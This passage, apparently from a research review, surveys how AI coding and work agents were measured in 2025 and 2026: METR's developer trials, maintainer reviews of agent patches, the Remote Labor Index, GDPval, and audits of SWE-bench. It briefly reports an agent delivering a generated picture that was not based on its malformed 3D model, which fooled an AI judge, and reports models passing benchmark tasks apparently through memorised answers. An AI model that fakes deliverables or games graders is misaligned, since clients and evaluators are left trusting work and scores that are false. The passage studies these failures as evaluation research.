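The recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited, reviewed the output, and were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and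 doing it by hand.

Simple arithmetic explains why this hurts an expert most. Suppose that trying the AI costs 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. It succeeds 40% of the time, after which the developer needs another 20 minutes to tidy up the code. Otherwise the developer has to start again by hand. For an expert who could do the task alone in 60 minutes, the average time with AI is

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 64 minutes,

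which is slightly worse than not trying. A newcomer to the project who would need 180 minutes alone takes 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 180 = 136 minutes, a saving of 24%. The numbers are invented, but they show that an agent with the same success rate can slow one person down and speed another up. They also show why a benchmark score can't be converted directly into time saved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between a third and a half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the harness, and failed attempts cost nothing on the benchmark. In the trial, each one cost a developer's time.

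The trial's data are consistent with this. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers rated as familiar and on those they could do without looking anything up. Some developers reported saving a lot of time on unfamiliar work. One who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project's history) estimated that AI had saved three hours.

Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the projects' size and unwritten rules mattered. Developers complained that the AI edited unrelated parts of large files or chose the wrong place for a change. It also couldn't know why an odd-looking line had to stay to support users of older versions. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor. Good documentation might supply some of this knowledge, but much of it is known only to the maintainers.

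One participant, the maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, later published an account of the experience. The maintainer completed 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. One was to write a large number of tests. Neighboring folders contained many examples, but the agent didn't follow simple conventions such as linking each test to the bug it covered. Even after the maintainer refined the instructions, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then make such bad mistakes that the maintainer had to restart the session. The task took four hours and 20 minutes instead of the forecast one hour. In another task, Google's Gemini produced long arguments for adding a constant that the official web standard doesn't contain.

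The maintainer nevertheless found some of the repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible became a kind of game. This may partly explain why people misjudge their speed. Becker and colleagues heard mixed reports about effort, but 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. They may have valued the ease or enjoyed the work more, even if they weren't faster.

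### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, but each worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them largely cancel out. Another 16 might still have reacted differently to the tools. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. Since the original interval starts at only +2%, the trial is moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, and much stronger evidence that AI did not give them the time savings of nearly 40% that the experts expected.

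Several checks supported the measured slowdown. On the same tasks, it was 25% using times from the recordings and 24% using the developers' own reports. Some pull requests were still waiting for review when the study ended, but even under extreme assumptions about them the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. In 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI, Becker and colleagues found three cases in which a developer had used it anyway. Unfamiliarity with the editor does not explain the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI.

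Critics also point out that these developers knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues agree, and say that AI could save developers a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. An earlier trial gives some support for this, since freelancers in it wrote a small, self-contained program 56% faster with Copilot. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* contrasts that trial with the METR result.

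The objection that the developers lacked practice with the tools is harder to settle. Almost all of them had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and was about 25% faster with AI. This seemed to support the objection, but after the paper appeared, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported more than 100 hours of experience. Counting both, the gain among the most practiced users falls to about zero, though two people are too few to show whether a few hundred hours of practice would help.

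The jsdom maintainer had little experience with agents before the trial, because an employer's rules barred most of them at work, but doubted that inexperience explained the slowdown. The maintainer found agent mode easy to learn and thought the bigger problem was that the agents needed constant supervision. The maintainer expected more from writing detailed instructions and running several agents at once on different tasks. The trial could not test this, because the maintainer and the agent worked on one task at a time.

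### The follow-up of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading quickly among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, and ten of them had also taken part in the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

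With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so even at face value the results don't establish that AI saved time.

METR's description of the first figure as "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, apparently mistaking −18% for another slowdown. Others made the opposite mistake and announced an 18% productivity gain. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objects to that reading because METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

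The cause of the change from +19% to −18% among the returning developers is also unclear. They had newer models and different tools, but they also had more practice and different tasks, and six of the original 16 were missing. The two confidence intervals overlap between +2% and +9%. To isolate the effect of a better model, researchers have to change only the model, as they did in several trials later in 2026.

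### How AI use spoiled the experiment

This kind of trial requires developers to do half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many were unwilling to. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when it ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access. In METR's follow-up, this reluctance to work without AI distorted the results in several ways.

More developers than before refused to take part, telling METR that they wouldn't do half their work without AI, even for pay. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the developers in the trial expect less from it on average. If these expectations are even roughly right, the average gain in the trial is smaller than the average gain among all developers.

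**Others took part but withheld tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. The effect of this can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. Over all ten tasks, it cuts the work from 600 minutes to

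6 × 57 + 4 × 30 = 462 minutes,

a saving of 23%. If the developer keeps the four best tasks for AI and submits only the other six, the trial finds a saving of 5%.

Random assignment can't correct this selection bias, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomized. It makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks but provides no information about the tasks developers left out.

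**Some developers left tasks unfinished after random assignment.** They were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. If developers give up on the hardest tasks without AI but complete equally hard ones with it, the completed tasks without AI are easier, which makes AI look slower than it is. METR judged this problem less severe than the loss of developers and tasks that never entered the trial.

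**Developers who ran several agents couldn't report their time reliably.** A developer might give an agent a task, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's attention. If the developer runs a second task the same way during that hour and reports clock time for both, the records show two hours of work for one hour worked. Reporting only the attention each task received would be more accurate, but people who switch between tasks all day can't easily reconstruct it.

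Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Time per task therefore no longer compares the same work done with and without AI.

METR (2026) concluded that, considering only the bias from missing people and tasks, its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial supports that assumption, since participants ranked their tasks well even though they greatly overestimated the savings. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also supports METR's conclusion. It found that AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole follow-up, with a saving of 12% on tasks where the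 developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. As a rough check, TFD then assumed that half of the possible tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the highest gains. This gave a saving of about 20%, but TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a high figure and did not offer it as a best guess.

Developers may refuse to work without AI even if it doesn't save them time, though. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down on average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who would have accepted the conditions at the old rate. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the trial can't separate the effect of those expectations from that of the pay cut.

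METR also concluded from its conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown was measured among maintainers of large projects who used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in February and March 2025, so it does not describe current tools. Even the follow-up took place before the release of Claude Fable 5. The first trial remains relevant for showing how badly people judged their own speed.

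### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI. The group included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

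METR distinguished value from speed because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of the ten it would take by hand. The researcher is ten times as fast on that job, but wouldn't have spent ten hours on something so minor without AI, so the gain in useful work is much smaller. Someone who remembers several such jobs may honestly report an enormous increase in speed.

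The survey's threefold speedup would mean that work took 67% less time. In the follow-up trial, even the most favorable end of the confidence interval for returning developers was 38% less. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and different work, and the trial lost many of the tasks with the largest gains. But the gap is wide, and there is good reason to distrust the survey's figure. Its respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the same month in which developers in METR's first trial believed they were faster with AI when they were slower.

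The sample was not representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to spend time on a long survey about AI. Most participants were paid, which may have attracted some people who were not enthusiasts. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have known from the earlier trial how easily people overestimate AI, which could have made their estimates either more accurate or too cautious. Their work may also differ from that of the other participants.

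METR looked closely at seven people who, on two or more questions, had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both claims were too high. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents could do. A fifth person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

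The survey shows that many heavy users of AI believe it is making their work increasingly valuable. Answering the same question for each date, respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times its level without AI in March 2025 and twice that level in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is recalled and the 2027 figure is a forecast, so the three are not equivalent to measurements taken in each year. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with their later reports, but the answers could be consistent and still be too high. Subtracting the error of about 40 percentage points found in the first trial wouldn't reliably correct them, because nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by the same amount.

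METR has considered other designs for future trials. It could pay more and keep the trials short, so that fewer people refuse. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the best ones but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each person to work either always or never with AI. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise because it would compare different people. Researchers can also study records of ordinary work without random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this with data from 718 companies.

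## 2025–2026: people review work that passed the tests

In METR's first trial, AI models slowed experienced developers down even though the models did fairly well on SWE-bench Verified. One possible explanation is that code can pass the tests and still need a lot of work before a project's maintainers will accept it. METR checked this by having people review code that agents had written.

### Eighteen tasks from the developer trial

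METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) uses 18 tasks from two projects in the trial. Fifteen come from stdlib, a very large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness, then ran the tests that came with the original human fix, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%).

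METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without changes. None of the 15 could be merged, including the four that passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. One also had a fault in its main function that the tests missed. The 11 attempts that failed the tests had more faults in their main functions but had the other problems about as often, so reviewers could infer little about the rest of the work from a pass.

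In one of the tasks, stdlib's developers wanted a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one. The agent's function worked and passed all 26 tests. But it was longer than the human version, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use a helper function already in the library. The agent also left out required tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

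Fixing the four attempts that passed would take an estimated 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time a maintainer takes to do such a task from scratch. The average for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out the time a developer spends finding out what is wrong. They still help explain the trial's result, since a good deal of work remained even when the agent got the logic right.

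Four passing attempts are a small sample. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, all four would fall short about 6% of the time. The reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' own maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code. Both projects also have strict rules, and many companies would care less about missing documentation.

### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

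In March 2026 METR published a larger study that dealt with several of these problems. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches came from earlier test runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

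METR put each patch into a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug. Maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub as they would any other contribution. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review easier to pass than a normal one.

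Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see how often the tests reject good work. The maintainers found a valid fix among them for only one of the 27 tasks they covered. For the main results, METR therefore assumed that the maintainers would have turned down every patch that failed the tests.

### Adjusting for noisy reviewers

Maintainers differ about what is good enough, and the same person may be stricter on some days than on others. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes without identifying them as such. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to something they would merge, so many of the refusals were probably about taste or small details.

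An agent whose patches were as good as the human fixes could therefore expect an acceptance rate of about 68%, and METR treated that rate as full marks:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68.

If the maintainers accept patches for 34% of a model's tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from simple algebra. If *S* is the average test score and *M* the average raw acceptance rate, then

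*S* − *M* = 34.9 and *S* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2.

Solving the two equations shows that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks (*S*) and produced a patch that the maintainers accepted on about 23% (*M*). The adjustment raises the 23% to about 33%.

The adjustment is sensible, but its size is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for work of that quality could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap is about 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

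Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch, an assumption that favors the agents. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were as good as the human ones, rather than 50%.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback. The 47 human fixes were finished versions, and developers usually revise their work after comments from reviewers. If a maintainer asked an agent to use an existing helper function, it might produce an acceptable patch a few minutes later. METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what the agents can do, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

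METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. The agents' adjusted results were still about half their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch. The most serious was that it didn't properly fix the bug. The others were that it fixed the bug but broke something else in the project, and that it worked but was poor code, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests are supposed to catch the first two problems but didn't always.

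The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly fixing the bug. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its patches worked and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

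In the sample, 61 of GPT-5's patches passed the tests, about as many as Claude Opus 4's (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5's (63). But GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. The exact values are uncertain because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, but METR considers it well established that grading by the tests gives much longer horizons.

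### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Test scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than adjusted acceptance rates did. If that continued, each new record on the benchmark would bring less improvement in usable code than the one before. However, this estimate comes from only five models and has a standard error of 5.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +20.

The result also depends heavily on GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't leading this benchmark when it came out. When METR counted only the leading models, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. GPT-5 probably matters so much because it appeared late in the period and combined a high test score with many rejections by reviewers. The trend also varied by project. Test scores rose faster than acceptance by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest, but acceptance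 rose faster by about 12 points a year in scikit-learn. The study is good evidence that a gap existed, but it doesn't reliably show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

The maintainers also couldn't run the automated checks that usually accompany a pull request, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The patches all came from one harness and were small. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 comparison, which may be why some patches passed review this time.

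The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the study's 24-point gap may not apply to Claude Fable 5, which scored 95% on the same benchmark. The gap for Claude Fable 5 could be similar or much smaller.

### The Remote Labor Index

Bug fixes in mature open-source projects are a small part of the work people do on computers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers more of it with 240 freelance projects, mostly from people who sell their services on Upwork. In one, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to go with a recorded voice-over. Other clients want 3D models, floor plans, sound effects, data analysis or small web games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

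The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with what the professional delivered. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work and consider it at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

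In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two. A difference of four projects is too small to rank the agents. The projects Manus completed were also cheaper than average, with a combined price of $1,720 out of $143,991 for all 240.

Many of the failures would have been obvious to any client. Nearly 18% of the agents' deliveries contained corrupt, empty or unusable files, and almost 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The most common problem was poor quality, which affected about 46% of deliveries. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

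Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work failed, so this is weak evidence that the reviews were reliable. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every delivery that reviewers had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard against mistaken passes.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. They also excluded back-end programming, because reviewers couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. The index therefore contains little work like the tasks in SWE-bench, and an agent could score low on it and still be very useful to programmers.

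### From six projects to 99

Scores on the index rose quickly during 2026. The numbers of projects below follow from the published percentages.

| Agent's model or name | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
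| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which takes them from Anthropic's published comparisons. The Fable 5 figure was provisional at first. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, American export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, when the rate stood at 16.1%. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, the rate would have fallen only to 14.6%.

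The agents' working conditions improved along with the models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's results page, gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety also gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision until it was satisfied or the money ran out.

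These changes make the test more like real use, since a customer would also choose good tools, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% can't be credited to the models alone. Price also matters to the customer, and the $150 limit is not far below $200, the median cost of a project when a person did it.

By November 2026, the best agent, Fable 5.2, matched the professional on about two in five projects. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 35% to 48%, so the improvement over Fable 5 is far too large to be due to chance.

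In the July results, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish some digital art or coding that takes a person hours, but had trouble transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Because their skills are so uneven, a single percentage is a poor guide to how they will do on any particular job.

### Why an AI judge didn't work

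Reviewing 240 projects by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both versions of a project in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its strictness so that its verdicts on four older agents matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3%. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Human reviewers had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

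The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking relative progress, but its absolute scores were far too high. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and agents are still weak at operating such software.

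A developer who used such a judge as the grader in training would be rewarding fakes like this one.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues released in autumn 2025, covers office and professional work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties.

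In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work at least as highly as a professional's in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

In autumn 2025, the best models equaled professionals in nearly half of the comparisons on GDPval but in only one project out of 40 on the Remote Labor Index, although graders on both tests judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a person's. The kind of work probably explains most of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as specific jobs that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own projects more often require an agent to produce something visual or audible and check it by looking or listening. They found that agents often failed to notice and correct their mistakes in such work.

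GDPval's designers picked industries by their contribution to the American economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. GDPx, a rival benchmark, instead tests fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Its selection suits someone who wants to follow the most advanced models, but GDPval's wider spread seems more useful for estimating how much ordinary office work an agent can do.

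Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent a clear assignment and the files it needs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents that improve on such tests to also become more useful in practice, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. An employee often has to work out what the assignment is, find the relevant files and ask colleagues for missing information.

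Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context themselves, and Epoch AI judged their work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A research plan that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be unusable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

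## 2026: audits find leaked and faulty benchmark tasks

Researchers spent much of 2026 checking benchmark tasks. They found that some tests rejected correct work, others accepted unfinished work, and some answers had already leaked to the models.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. This process confirmed serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although professional developers had approved all 138 in a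 2024 review.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that was too narrow because it required a detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the user's report never mentions. If an agent fixes the diagrams but picks another name, the test file crashes at the import and the agent fails.

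In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One task came from a Sympy pull request that fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

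OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning nevertheless names the parameter, dates it to around Django 4.1, and includes a plan to add it.

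To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see each task's description, human fix and tests, and it had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. When an answer revealed a lot, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away.

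All three models could recall parts of some tasks. Given a task's number and half a sentence of its description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote out the condition the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the corrected rule for valid usernames from the task's number alone.

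These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall. A model that produces a fix after persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task normally. Memory of the benchmark is also hard to separate from ordinary knowledge of Django, since `edit_only` appears in the public release notes and an experienced Django developer might know it. But the agent is supposed to be working on code from before the parameter existed, and on a company's private code it would have no later release notes to draw on.

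### A ceiling near 84%

The faulty tasks put a rough ceiling on the score of a model without prior knowledge. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works out, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the model failed all 82 and solved everything else, its score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That is 475 tasks, so even if Fable 5 passed every sound task, it also passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. By the same calculation, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.8, which Agentpedia lists at 88.6%, passed at least 25 faulty tasks.

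One possible explanation is that models have memorized the human fix and can reproduce the function name or extra behavior that the tests require. OpenAI favored this explanation and concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

Models may also have become better at guessing unstated requirements. Programmers follow conventions, so someone who has read a lot of Django code can often predict what its developers would name a new function or how they would word an error message. Niederman and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of tasks that leave out such details could strengthen this skill.

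Or some of the 82 tasks may have been hard rather than impossible. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, which includes tasks it solved some of the time. A careful agent may also pass an overly broad test by fixing related bugs that nobody mentioned.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. Each judge read a task's description and tests and decided whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail. The method flagged a task only if both judges said yes. On tasks that people had already assessed, it caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%.

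One task is to fix a Django date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the program to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which the task description doesn't mention. Returning what the user typed would also stop the crash, and Django already does that for other invalid dates.

The 30 best submissions on the benchmark's public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. Even agents weaker than Fable 5 can therefore solve many of the flagged tasks. But Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks in total, so it passed at least 92 of the 117 flagged ones, or 79%. Better programming alone is unlikely to explain such a high pass rate, because these tasks are hard partly due to requirements that the agent can't read anywhere. Fable 5 must have been much better than the earlier agents at either remembering those requirements or guessing them, and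 the score doesn't show which. Testing it on new tasks with the same kind of fault could distinguish the two, because only a model that relied on memory would do much worse on them.

### SWE-Bench Pro: recommended in February, rejected in July

When OpenAI published the audit on 23 February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro. The same probe had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

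The best score on the new test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI had checked in two ways. Agents that could run the code investigated each task, and a researcher then made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

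OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with this benchmark. Fable 5 led it with 80.3% (some tables give 80.0%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. But Scale AI, which built the benchmark, later found more to repair than OpenAI had.

The ceiling calculation can be repeated here, with one change. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too thin, and these don't stop a correct solution from passing. Thin tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Leaving them out gives

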